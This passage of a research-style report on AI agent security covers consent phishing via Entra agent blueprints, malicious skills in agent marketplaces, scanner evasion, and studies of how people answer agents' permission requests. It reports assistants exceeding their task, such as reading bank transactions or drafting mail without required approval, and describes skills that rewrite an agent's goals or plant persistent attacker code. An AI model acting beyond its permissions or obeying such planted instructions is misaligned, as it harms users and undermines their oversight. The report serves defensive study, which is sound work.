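The demonstration required the attacker to already have a powerful role at the company, and the subsidiary to have given an agent the ability to get into anyone's account. If the agent could only have read the staff directory, the same stolen credential would have yielded a list of names. Customers decide what a supplier's agents may do, even though they can't control how well the supplier protects its credentials.

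Cyberhaven's customers were exposed in much the same way when an attacker gained access to its browser extension. With a blueprint, the credential works as soon as the attacker adds it, so they don't need to distribute an update.

### Letting ordinary users create blueprints

While Proofpoint was preparing its findings, Microsoft was making blueprints easier to create. Users had previously needed an administrator's role or a special developer role to create one. On October 13, Microsoft told customers that from November 4 any user could create blueprints unless an administrator turned this off. The rollout was due to finish by the end of November, according to Topedia Blog's *Control who can create agent blueprints in Microsoft Entra* (2026).

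It may have begun early. In *Entra ID Agent Blueprint*, Carius reports seeing a user create an agent in at least one tenant on October 28.

Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints*, welcomes the new setting but says it is "absolutely not OK" to have it on by default. Administrators who miss the notice will leave it on without knowing it. Agder in the cloud points out that this setting is separate from the one that stops users from registering ordinary apps, so administrators who have blocked app registration may wrongly assume that they have blocked blueprints too. Turning off the blueprint setting later does not remove blueprints that users have already made.

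Antipov writes that the change gives attackers more options. It makes little difference to BluePhishing as Proofpoint demonstrated it, because the attacker creates the blueprint in their own tenant, where they can give themselves any role. It matters more when an attacker has hijacked an ordinary employee's account, because they could then create a blueprint inside the organisation and keep its credential after the employee changed their password. Someone would still have to grant permissions to the blueprint's agents, but colleagues might trust a request from an internal blueprint more than one from outside.

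Turning the setting off would not stop BluePhishing either, because the setting determines who can create new blueprints in the tenant, not who can approve a blueprint that an outsider has already made. According to Topedia Blog, it also does not affect whether people can create agents from existing blueprints, or the rules in products such as Microsoft Foundry, which have their own controls.

### Limiting and watching outside blueprints

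The approval is the best place to stop BluePhishing, because approving a blueprint automatically grants the right to create agents. An organisation can use its consent policies to prevent employees from approving outside blueprints and send those requests to an administrator. Microsoft says the administrator can see a list of the permissions declared as required in the blueprint. This list may be the clearest view of the permissions the administrator ever gets, because the inherited permissions were missing from the tools Proofpoint checked afterwards.

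Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) suggests asking who controls an agent, how it authenticates and what it can access. An agent created from an outside blueprint is always controlled by another organisation. Datadog advises treating any permission given to such an agent as a permission given to the publisher's whole tenant, and asking whether the publisher could supply a version for the customer to create in its own tenant. The customer would then control the credentials. This would suit a subsidiary, or software that the customer runs itself. It would help less with a service that runs on the publisher's servers, because the publisher would still need a credential to operate the agents.

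Microsoft bars agents from certain roles, such as Global Administrator, and from certain permissions, which limits the damage if a bad blueprint gets through. But Datadog found in June that an agent could still be an Exchange Administrator, who manages an organisation's mail system, or a Global Reader, who can view settings and data across the tenant. In July, agents could still hold the permission that the Temporary Access Agent used to get into other accounts. Administrators therefore have to check for such permissions themselves.

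Entra's audit logs record every new agent identity and can show how it was created. Microsoft and Proofpoint both recommend alerts for these events. The alerts should work best in an organisation that uses few agents, where a new one from an unfamiliar publisher stands out. In a company whose staff make agents in Copilot Studio every day, an alert for each would soon become tiresome, and it would make more sense to watch for agents created from another organisation's blueprints. Proofpoint also recommends searching for suspicious blueprints by their permanent identifier, which is more reliable than searching by name because an attacker can call a blueprint almost anything.

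Monitoring is less effective against a stolen credential. The publisher can set up an alert for new credentials on its blueprint, but its customers cannot see those credentials. Datadog explains that a customer's sign-in logs show when an outside blueprint has used a secret, a password-like string that is easier to leak than a certificate. It suggests asking the developer to switch to something safer. The logs do not show a credential that a thief has added but not yet used. Microsoft was also developing automatic detection of risky agents, but in July its documentation listed all of these detections as offline.

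## Malicious skills in agent marketplaces

A skill gives an agent a new ability, such as extracting tables from PDF files. People find skills in online marketplaces, and in early 2026 attackers uploaded more than a thousand malicious ones to one marketplace in about ten days. A BluePhishing attacker gets no access until someone accepts a consent screen. An attacker who publishes a malicious skill can skip that step, because people add the skill to an agent that already has access.

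### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which contains a name and a short description, then instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also contain scripts and reference material. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026), Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it.

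An agent loads a skill in stages.

1. At the start of a session, the agent reads the name and description of each installed skill.
2. When the user asks for something that seems to match a description, the agent reads that skill's full instructions.
3. The agent follows the instructions, which may tell it to open other files in the folder or run a script.

This saves the agent from reading every skill before each task. It also means the user doesn't decide when a skill runs. Someone who asks for help with a PDF may set off a skill they installed months ago and have forgotten.

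Installing a skill usually means copying its folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that this gives the skill's author authority to direct an agent that already has access. If the agent can run commands on the user's computer and send mail through a connector, the author can use the skill to instruct it to do both. Installation adds no new access, so the mail provider sees the same agent using permission the user has already granted and has no reason to show a consent screen.

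In many set-ups, but not all, installing a malicious skill gives it complete control over the agent's identity. Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, makes this claim without the qualification. Li and colleagues point out that the same skill runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's Claude API but can have the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code now also offers isolation as an option.

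The skill format includes a field that lists tools the agent may use without asking the user first. The field looks like a list of permissions but, unlike the scopes on a consent screen, does not limit access. In at least one major agent, tools left off the list also remain available. The skill's author writes the list, and nothing checks it against the skill's contents.

### ClawHavoc

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that became very popular at the start of 2026. Its users often let it run commands, change files and use their accounts with other services. They get skills for it from ClawHub, its official marketplace. At that time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish skills there.

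The first malicious skill appeared on ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace, on January 27, according to *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy. On January 31, seven attackers uploaded 386 more. Koi (2026) disclosed the campaign the next day and named it ClawHavoc. By February 5, Antiy had found 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's history and traced them to twelve accounts, two of which had uploaded 1,067 (90%).

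The attackers chose names that people would search for or type by mistake. Some skills had names such as "google-workspace" and "gmail-integration", and others had misspellings of "ClawHub". Many offered to track cryptocurrency wallets or trade on prediction markets, which attracted users with something worth stealing.

Most of the deception was in the documentation. A typical skill came with 500 to 700 lines of plausible instructions, probably written by an AI model, that listed a helper program as a prerequisite. On Windows, the helper was a password-protected archive that scanners could not open, and the instructions included the password. On a Mac, the user had to paste a command into the terminal. In the Mac sample that Antiy analysed, the command installed Atomic macOS Stealer, an existing program that collects saved passwords, browser cookies, chat logs and cryptocurrency wallets.

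Antiy describes a person being fooled into installing the helper, much as ConsentFix victims were fooled into pasting a web address. But an agent that can run commands may install the helper itself, without the user pasting anything, because the instructions present installation as part of the task.

Other skills worked without a helper. One did email the user a weather forecast, but it also sent the attacker a file containing the user's keys for paid AI services.

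The number of people the campaign harmed is hard to estimate. The sixty skills still available when Antiy published its analysis had 14,285 downloads between them. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* that download figures can be artificially inflated. Inflated figures would make a malicious skill look popular and would be a poor guide to the number of victims.

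### What ClawHub changed

ClawHub's operators removed most of the malicious skills by hand. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, added a button for reporting a skill, and ClawHub began hiding any skill that three users had reported. Antiy called this necessary but far from sufficient. People can report a skill only after they encounter it, and many victims of password-stealing malware never learn which program took their passwords. An attacker with three accounts could presumably also use the rule to hide a legitimate skill.

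The uploads continued, and by February 16 Koi's count of malicious skills had risen from 341 to 824, while the marketplace had grown from 2,857 skills to more than 10,700. The new malicious skills included fake security scanners.

ClawHub has since added automated security checks and shows the results on each skill's page. The page for *Brand Frontend*, a skill that generates landing pages, includes a check by NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner and advice on what to do before installing. Pandey and colleagues, who scanned skills on ClawHub in the summer of 2026, still found no documented requirement that skills be reviewed before publication. The results give a useful warning to users who read them, but the checks do little for someone who tells an agent to find and install a skill on its own.

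### Why the counts differ

Published counts of malicious skills range from dozens to more than a thousand, and the share of skills found to be malicious varies even more. Researchers looked at different marketplaces at different times and required different amounts of evidence before calling a skill malicious.

In January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two registries that list skills from public GitHub repositories (*Do Not Mention This to the User*, 2026). They used pattern matching and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious skills. They then ran each one in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys as bait, and recorded what it read and where it sent data. This left 762 skills for two researchers to review by hand, and they confirmed 157 as malicious. The registries removed all 157.

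Liu and colleagues treat 157 as a minimum. They did not run the 94,093 skills that had matched no suspicious pattern, and each test run lasted at most a minute. In a sample of the suspicious skills that passed, 93% contained triggers that had not gone off during the run. A dormant trigger may be harmless, but the test would have missed a skill that waits a week before stealing anything.

In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected malicious skills for testing scanners. They started from public reports, searched for other malicious skills by the same accounts, and recovered deleted ones from old versions of GitHub repositories. Two researchers checked each skill. The final collection contains 703 malicious skills from 50 ClawHub accounts. It shows what kinds of attack people have published, but not how common they are, because the researchers looked only for skills that were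 already under suspicion.

Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned about 134,000 skills from three marketplaces, including ClawHub. They set their detector to raise few alarms, then reviewed 359 flagged skills by hand and confirmed 131 as malicious. Of those 131, 82 were disguised as harmless tools.

| Count by | Where | Malicious skills | Skills examined | Share |
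|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antiy | ClawHub, including deleted skills | 1,184 packages | No comparable total | n/a |
| Koi, first count | ClawHub | 341 | 2,857 | 12% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, including deleted skills | 76 | 3,984 | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | 157 | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues | LobeHub, skills.sh and ClawHub | 131 | About 134,000 | 0.1% |
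| Guo and colleagues | ClawHub | 703 | Selected from known cases | n/a |

Koi's 12% and the 0.16% of Liu and colleagues can both be right. Koi examined ClawHub just after a mass upload, while Liu and colleagues took their snapshot of two other registries in the month before most of that upload. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who work for the security company Snyk, examined much the same marketplace as Koi but counted only cases they had confirmed by hand. They found at least one critical problem in 534 skills but had no time to review everything their scanner flagged.

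A few prolific attackers can also change any of these figures quickly. One attacker was behind 54% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, and two accounts uploaded 81% of those that Guo and colleagues collected. The number of attackers may therefore be a better measure of the threat than the number of skills, though attackers are harder to count because one person can open many accounts.

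### Mostly ordinary malware

Of the 703 skills in MalSkillBench, 607 used a fake prerequisite like those in ClawHavoc. These skills were harmless wrappers, and the damage came from the program they asked the user or agent to install. Guo and colleagues conclude that most of these attacks are carried over from software packages. One calculator skill contained the same code for remotely controlling a computer as an earlier malicious Python package, apart from the address it connected to.

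The timing of the attack is new. A malicious software package usually acts when someone installs it or loads it into a program, whereas a malicious skill acts while the agent is working on a task. Reading a password file can then look like part of setting up a login. Agents also run commands constantly, which makes a malicious one harder to notice.

Only twelve of the 703 skills attacked the agent itself, by changing its goals or the instructions it follows. Some of these are closer to consent phishing than the password-stealing skills are. Two rewrote the agent's stated purpose and told it to collect other agents' instructions and spread. Another, called "project-init", changed the settings of the user's coding agent so that each new session fetched and ran code from the attacker. The attacker would still have a way in even if the user stopped using the skill. An agent altered like this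 is in effect a planted agent, even though its owner chose and installed it in good faith.

Because most real attacks deliver known malware, ordinary antivirus tools catch many of them. VirusTotal, Google's service that checks files with many antivirus engines, detected 88% of the 703 skills. It detected 22% of the full benchmark of 3,944 skills, most of which Guo and colleagues had generated with a language model to cover attacks that are rare or absent in the marketplaces. The lower figure therefore reflects how VirusTotal might perform against future attacks more than how it performs against current ones.

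Scanners that use a language model to read a skill's instructions did better on the full benchmark but raised more false alarms. The best, from the software company Sentry, caught 98% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 937 of 4,000 harmless ones. If a marketplace had 100,000 skills and 160 were malicious, as in the snapshot that Liu and colleagues took, a scanner with those rates would flag almost all the malicious skills and about 23,000 harmless ones. The harmless skills in the test were among ClawHub's most popular, so the false alarm rate might be lower elsewhere, but a marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would lose a large part of its catalogue.

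### Malice and excessive capability

A skill written without malicious intent can still be dangerous to install. In a study published in October 2026, Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills from skillsmp and ClawHub. They had a language model read every file in each skill, and they ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox. They then gave each skill one score for signs of malicious intent and another for exposure, meaning how much harm could result from what the skill can do with an agent's access.

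The researchers judged 338 skills, or 5.4%, to be malicious or suspicious. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly published as hacking tools, which may partly explain why the 5.4% figure is much higher than those from other studies. Far more skills had broad capabilities. Half could run commands, and 13% could read passwords, keys or similar credentials. Of the skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 showed no sign of malice and 315 showed some.

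A scanner that looks only for malice passes those 1,306, correctly by its own standard. It searches for evidence that the author means harm, such as a hidden command or a known malicious program, and an honest author leaves none. For example, the check on ClawHub's page for Brand Frontend doesn't suggest a criminal author. It describes a coherent landing-page generator but warns that the skill lets the agent install software and use an API key before the user has clearly agreed.

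Excessive capability matters even when a skill's author is honest. Someone may hijack the author's account, as happened with Cyberhaven's browser extension, or an instruction injected into a web page may mislead the agent while it uses the skill. In either case, the harm depends on what the agent can access at that moment. Pandey and colleagues found 397 skills that could both read credentials and send data over the network, and they suggest that marketplaces review such combinations by hand.

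One objection to counting capabilities this way is that most useful skills need some. A skill that deploys software, for example, has to run commands and use a key. Pandey and colleagues also found that more popular skills tended to have more exposure, probably because they do more. Whether a capability is excessive depends on the task, so a reviewer can't judge it from a list of capabilities alone and still has to ask, for instance, why a landing-page generator needs a password.

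Skill developers' declarations are little help with that question. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable headers listed any pre-approved tools, and 457 of those lists left out something the skill could do. The format has no way to list access to credentials.

Three of the study's five authors work at Metano Labs, the company that built and runs the scanner. The scanner's verdicts are scores from a language model, and repeated scans gave the same verdict only 84% of the time. The researchers read in full 140 randomly chosen skills that had been rated benign and found no missed threats. This supports the main finding that many high-exposure skills are not malicious, but the exact share of malicious ones remains uncertain.

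### AIR's fake skill

In June 2026 the security company AIR reported that it had placed a fake skill on about 26,000 agents. AIR presented the skill, "brand-landingpage", as a way to build a landing page with Google's design tool Stitch. AIR's account is titled *Story of Skills*, according to *Partnering with Air*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company.

To make the skill look reputable, AIR first submitted it to a GitHub collection of 156 skills that had about 36,000 stars, the site's equivalent of likes. The maintainers accepted it within days, so the skill appeared under the collection's star count, which it had not helped to earn. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers, who were less likely than programmers to read its instructions.

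The instructions were to install a Stitch component by following the documentation at a web address that AIR owned. At first, the address led to Google's genuine documentation. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, which AIR used to count the agents. A criminal's script could have done anything the agent could do.

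According to The Hacker News (2026), every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill safe because they examined the package but not the page it linked to. Gen Agent Trust Hub's April 23 audit, *brand-landingpage* (2026), did record the link's address, but described it as the vendor's own domain and the installation as standard procedure. A second audit on May 2 also passed the skill. Before AIR changed anything, opening the page would have shown only Google's real documentation, but checking who owned the domain might have exposed the trick.

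The figure of 26,000 comes only from AIR, which promoted its upcoming marketplace of vetted skills in the same write-up. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* treats the number as unconfirmed but the method as sound. Three weeks earlier, researchers at the security company Trail of Bits got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners used by the registry skills.sh. They said this worked because an attacker can keep changing a skill until it passes, while the scanner checks a fixed package.

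Combining scanners may help less than expected. The Next Web cites research in which all seven major scanners tested flagged fewer than one in 500 of the skills that at least one of them had flagged. A marketplace would miss nearly all malicious skills if it blocked only those flagged by every scanner, but blocking everything flagged by any scanner would remove many legitimate skills.

### Version pinning and content hashes

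Pinning a version means telling the agent to use one exact release of a skill, say 1.4.2, until someone changes the pin. Without a pin, the agent may use the newest release, as browsers do with extensions.

A careless marketplace might still let an author replace the files behind a version number. A content hash, a short string of characters computed from every byte of a file or package, can reveal the replacement, because changing even a single comma produces a different string. The person who approves a skill records its hash. Before loading the skill, the agent's software computes the hash again and stops if the two differ. An attacker who takes over the author's account can publish new files, but cannot in practice make them match the old hash.

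Pinning protects against harmless skills that later turn malicious. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes such a campaign on skills.sh, where attackers copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. Zenity Labs counted 1.7 million downloads for one family of these skills. A user who had pinned the harmless version would have kept it. Pinning would not have helped against ClawHavoc, because its skills were malicious from the start and a hash only confirms that the user has the same files as everyone else.

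AIR's skill is a harder case because its files never had to change. The pinned version would have passed every check while the agent read new instructions from the web. Antipov (2026), in *26 000 ИИ-агентов скачали «полезный инструмент»*, therefore advises companies to pin the skill and also recheck linked pages whenever they change. A company could also copy the documentation into the skill before approving it, so that the hash covers both. That doesn't suit a skill that must read live web pages, but installation instructions rarely need to be live.

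Some legitimate skills update themselves. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe one for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that checks for new instructions every few hours and saves them over the old ones. Whoever controls Moltbook's website could redirect the agents of its 1.5 million users. A hash check would stop the agent from loading the altered skill, but it would also break the skill's automatic updates.

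A skill's dependencies need to be pinned too. Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 skills that declared dependencies, and 2,830 of them left at least one unpinned. Once versions are pinned, somebody has to review each new one, as with browser extensions. A company can reduce that work by keeping its own catalogue of approved skills, so that one person checks each update for everybody. Home users have no such person, and most probably can't judge whether a change to a script is safe.

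### One-click installation of MCP servers

An MCP server is a program that uses the Model Context Protocol to offer an agent tools, such as one for searching a database or creating a calendar event. Each tool has a name, a description and a list of accepted inputs. Li and colleagues consider this safer than a skill's free-form instructions. But they note that people usually install servers straight from a code repository, with no mandatory review, and that a server may run on the user's computer with the user's access.

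One-click installation saves people from editing a settings file. A button on a web page opens the AI application with the server's details already filled in, and the application asks the user to confirm. For a remote server, the main detail is the web address, and an OAuth consent screen may follow if the server needs an account. For a local server, the main detail is the command that will download and start the program.

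A typical prompt shows the server's name and the address or command. Whoever made the button chose the name, so it doesn't prove who made the server, just as the name "Google Docs" on the worm's consent screen in 2017 didn't prove that the app came from Google. The command is more informative to someone who can read it, but it may name a package without showing what the package does. If the command specifies the latest version, the same approval can start different code next week.

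The prompt usually leaves out which files the program can read. A local server without isolation may be able to read every file the user can open. The prompt may also omit the tool descriptions, even though the agent's model reads them and a malicious server can hide instructions in them.

A local server is a program that starts running as soon as the application launches it, so it can copy files before the agent uses any tool. Many applications ask the user again before the agent uses a tool, which can make the first click seem less important, but this copying doesn't trigger that request because the agent hasn't taken any action.

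## Experiments on how people answer agents' permission requests

Android phones were an early test of whether people read a list of permissions before accepting it. Android used to show the list once, at installation, and the user could either accept everything or cancel. *Android Permissions*, by Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), reported on an online survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to permissions while installing an app. In the laboratory, 42% did not know that permissions existed. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. The lists did help some people, since a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation.

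An AI agent can ask for permission again each time before it acts, so the user can compare the request with the task. Researchers have begun to test whether people make better decisions at that point.

### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Some of these were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

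One group approved or refused each action. In another group, an AI model allowed actions it judged to fit the task and asked the participant about the rest. The last group set rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approved each action | AI model chose what to ask | Wrote rules in advance |
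|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions that went ahead | 40% | 46% | 60% |
| Necessary actions blocked | 5.9% | 3.1% | At least 2.9% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

(The 2.9% counts only the necessary actions that "never" rules blocked. Participants may have refused others when asked.)

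The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, their rate of blocking unrequested actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who approved each action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). The gap with the AI model's group was about 15 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan added some people to the rule-writing group after random assignment ended, and excluding them made both gaps larger.

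The rules had little effect because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask me first" and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group ran automatically under a rule. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose a "never" rule for private information, which would have blocked two unrequested actions and no necessary ones, although they could not have known that beforehand.

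Some participants also approved actions they had ruled out when asked about similar situations before the simulated day. Participants who had answered "never" were later asked to approve such an action in 56 cases, and they approved it in 24.

Yan concludes that letting people write their own rules does not by itself protect them better, and that "ask" is not a neutral compromise between "allow" and "never". In the AI model's group, the model identified all seven unrequested actions and asked about each, but people approved almost half of them. A better detector would not have helped this group unless it could also block actions or persuade people to refuse.

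Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control, so asking users whether they feel in control is a poor way to judge a permission system. However, the experiment was an online simulation that took about 11 minutes and did not involve participants' own money or messages. People might refuse more often if saying yes meant letting an assistant read their real bank transactions.

### Prompt fatigue and bounded choices

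People who get many permission requests may start to approve them without reading, a problem known as prompt fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. How closely participants checked an agent depended partly on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. The researchers warn that a permission system should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may result from fatigue.

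Yan's experiment does not show prompt fatigue. The group with the most prompts refused the most unrequested actions. But 18 prompts in one session may be too few to cause fatigue, since someone who uses an agent at work could see that many every morning for months.

Many agents let users skip future prompts with an "Always allow" button, which can grant far more than the user intends. If someone presses it when an agent asks permission to email a brochure to a customer, the agent may then be able to email any file to anyone. Conleash, a research prototype, offers narrower choices. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., 2026) describes how Conleash determines those choices for agents that use MCP tools.

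1. Conleash intercepts each request to a tool before the tool runs. A language model describes the request by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the action does, such as reading or deleting.
2. Conleash compares the request with the rules the user has already approved. A rule covers the request only if the request is no broader than the rule in any of the four properties. In symbols, a rule (s′, d′, t′, E′) covers a request (s, d, t, E) if s ≤ s′, d ≤ d′, t ≤ t′ and E ⊆ E′, where ≤ means "no broader than".
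3. If an approved rule covers the request, the tool runs without a prompt. Users can also write prohibitions, such as "never send files outside this project to external recipients", which override any approval.
4. If no rule settles the matter, Conleash asks the user. It creates the choices by widening the request a little at a time, for example from one file to its folder and then to the whole project. The user's choice becomes a new rule.

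If a user allows an agent looking for prices to search a company's sales folder, the agent can search that folder again without asking, but searching the user's whole home directory triggers a new prompt. Conleash also tracks sensitive data, so a rule against sending a confidential file still applies after the agent compresses it.

The language model only describes the request. A conventional program then applies the rules, so the same description leads to the same decision unless the rules change. The model can still describe a request wrongly, and in the prototype it took almost five seconds per request.

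Li and colleagues tested Conleash with 16 people and nine tasks. In six tasks, they compared it with ordinary "Allow", "Deny" and "Always allow" buttons, and each person did three of these tasks with each system. In four of the six, the agent went beyond what the user had asked, for example by emailing confidential revenue figures to outside contractors. In the other three tasks, participants wrote a prohibition and then worked with a live agent under Conleash.

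Before the test, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always allow" just to dismiss prompts. During the test, participants chose a lasting permission in 46% of their decisions with Conleash and 13% with the ordinary buttons. Conleash's permissions were narrower, and they let it approve 42% of tool requests without a prompt. It correctly enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions, and the three it failed to enforce correctly were vague, such as "don't touch my photos". Fifteen participants preferred Conleash and one had no preference.

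Sixteen people are enough to show a preference this strong, but too few to measure uncommon mistakes. If one user in ten would make a particular dangerous choice, there is almost a one-in-five chance that nobody in a group of 16 would make it. The participants were recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, more than half used AI agents daily, and one of the researchers moderated each session. They may have been more careful than usual, or more inclined to praise the new system.

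Li and colleagues report how often participants granted lasting permissions, but they also leave out the most important result for security, which is how often participants refused when the agent went too far. Participants granted narrower permissions but granted them more often, so it is unclear whether agents ended up with less access overall.

In a separate test that did not depend on users' choices, the researchers replayed 50 work sessions from six developers. The sessions contained 291 actions outside the limits of earlier approvals. Conleash detected 278 of them, and the automatic mode in Claude Code stopped six. The comparison favours Conleash because the researchers used its definition of a limit. They acknowledge that the automatic mode is meant instead to stop actions that are dangerous in themselves.

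### Predicting what someone would decide

Software could reduce prompts further by learning how a person usually answers and then answering for them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people what data an imaginary personal assistant could share with various tools. Participants could answer "always", "never", or yes or no for that occasion only. The researchers then built a model that predicted each person's answers from their other answers, their background and the answers of similar people.

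The model was right 85.1% of the time. When it answered only the requests it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left about three quarters of the requests to the user. The test covered only "always" and "never" answers, not cases in which people wanted to be asked again, which are probably harder to predict.

About 69% of the answers in the test were approvals, so a program that approved everything would have been right that often. The model was right only 66.9% of the time for people whose earlier decisions it had not been given. Its accuracy rose by almost 11 percentage points when it was given their answers for one to four tasks.

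The model's wrong approvals are more serious than its wrong refusals. It refused 14.8% of the requests that people had approved, which would be a nuisance but could usually be put right. It approved 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, and nobody can take back a passport number once an agent has sent it to the wrong company. About one in 14 of the model's approvals was wrong. A real system could require more confidence before approving than before refusing, but it would then prompt people more often.

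Even a correct prediction of a person's answer could repeat that person's mistake. Wu and colleagues compared people's answers with the data each task needed, and found that 97% of participants had shared something unnecessary at least once. Participants shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they thought it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they recognised that it wasn't.

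A prediction that copies such a mistake still raises the accuracy figure. If someone approves everything because they are tired of prompts, the model will learn to do the same, and they will no longer see the requests that might have made them reconsider. Wu and colleagues recommend leaving uncertain cases to the user and letting people revoke decisions. It would also make sense never to approve access to passwords, identity documents or payment details automatically, however confident the model is.

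### What current products ask

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They observed the agents from the outside because the companies do not publish the code that makes permission decisions.

| Agent | What it asked, and when | What enforced the answer |
|---|---|---|
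| Claude chatbot | Depending on the setting for each permission, it could ask before an action | The user's answer and software checks, but an AI model sometimes approved an action instead |
| Claude Cowork (desktop) | Before it read or deleted files in a folder | The user's answer, then the agent's own compliance |
| Codex (desktop) | Before actions, by default | The user's answer, or an AI reviewer if the user turned it on |
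| ChatGPT chat | Before every action that needed permission | The user's answer |
| ChatGPT agent mode (remote browser) | Nothing, as there were no permission settings for the browser | No user decision to enforce |

The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when that action was set to "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. Creating a draft that the user has requested does little harm, but the setting led users to expect that they would decide. They could rule out automatic approval only by blocking Claude from using the tool altogether.

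In the test, ChatGPT's chat mode asked before it used Gmail through a connector, but its agent mode could open the same mailbox in its remote browser without asking. OpenAI has since changed the chat mode with the controls it announced on June 8.

The commercial agents tended either to ask constantly or to let an AI model decide with little explanation. Many of the 21 proposed systems try to avoid that choice. Twelve reduce the work of setting permissions, eleven express permissions in a mathematically precise form, and twelve enforce them without relying on an AI model's judgement. None does all three, and the researchers found only six that clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

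The proposals have a more basic gap for planted agents, which serve an attacker from the start. Most are meant to control an agent that makes mistakes or that someone has misled through prompt injection, and all but one assume that the agent and its provider are honest.

### Understanding a request and spotting a dishonest one

If people approve bad requests mainly because they don't understand them, better screens would solve much of the problem. The Android study supports this view, since so few people could explain the permissions. Users' median rating of how well they understood what they were authorising was also higher with Conleash (5 out of 5) than with the ordinary buttons (4).

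Yan's results suggest that clear wording is not enough. Everyone who was asked saw the same plain descriptions, and "Read your recent bank transactions" is hard to misunderstand. Yet 35% of the people asked to approve each action allowed this one, as did 65% of the rule-writers the assistant asked. They may have thought the transactions would help with planning the trip, or they may have trusted the assistant.

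A victim of consent phishing can understand the permission perfectly and still be wrong about who is asking for it. In the FBI's cases, a clearer explanation of file access might have made the request more convincing, because file access fitted the supposed journalist's story. The target needed some sign that the requester was dishonest, such as an app registered only the day before. The account provider could show the registration date, but it cannot know whether the journalist is real.

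None of these studies put participants under a social engineering attack, in which someone uses a false story to win their trust.

- Felt and colleagues studied how people installed ordinary apps.
- Yan's assistant exceeded its task without any outside attacker.
- Li and colleagues excluded malicious tool servers from the threats that Conleash addresses.
- Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners about their normal work.
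- Michael and Roesner tested products themselves.

Wu and colleagues came closest to simulating an attack. They requested unnecessary data in five of the 20 permission questions each person answered, and warned participants that the agent or its tools might ask for too much. But nobody tried to persuade participants that the extra data was needed, and a real attacker would not warn them.

It is hard to say whether people would do better or worse in a real attack. A convincing story and a deadline would probably make them less careful, but the risk to their own accounts might make them more careful. A useful experiment would give some participants an honest reason to install an agent and others a false one, then show both groups the same screen. A good screen would make the deceived group refuse more often without discouraging many of the others. Researchers would have to deceive some participants,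 but many employers already deceive staff by sending them fake phishing emails.

Even the best screen also has to appear. AgentForger's victims would not have seen a new consent screen at all.

### What a screen for a persistent agent should state

A permission screen for a persistent agent needs to cover more than an ordinary app's does, and the experiments have tested only parts of such a screen.

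| Item | What the screen should state | Tested or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Who made the agent, what the provider has checked about them, and how long they have been publishing | Only proposed for agents. Consent screens for apps already name the publisher, but these studies did not measure whether that helps people refuse |
| Accounts reached | Every mailbox, file store and chat service the agent can use, including those connected earlier | Partly tested. Conleash let people limit access to particular files and recipients, but did not show a full list of accounts at installation |
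| Schedule | How often the agent runs, and what else can start it | Only proposed |
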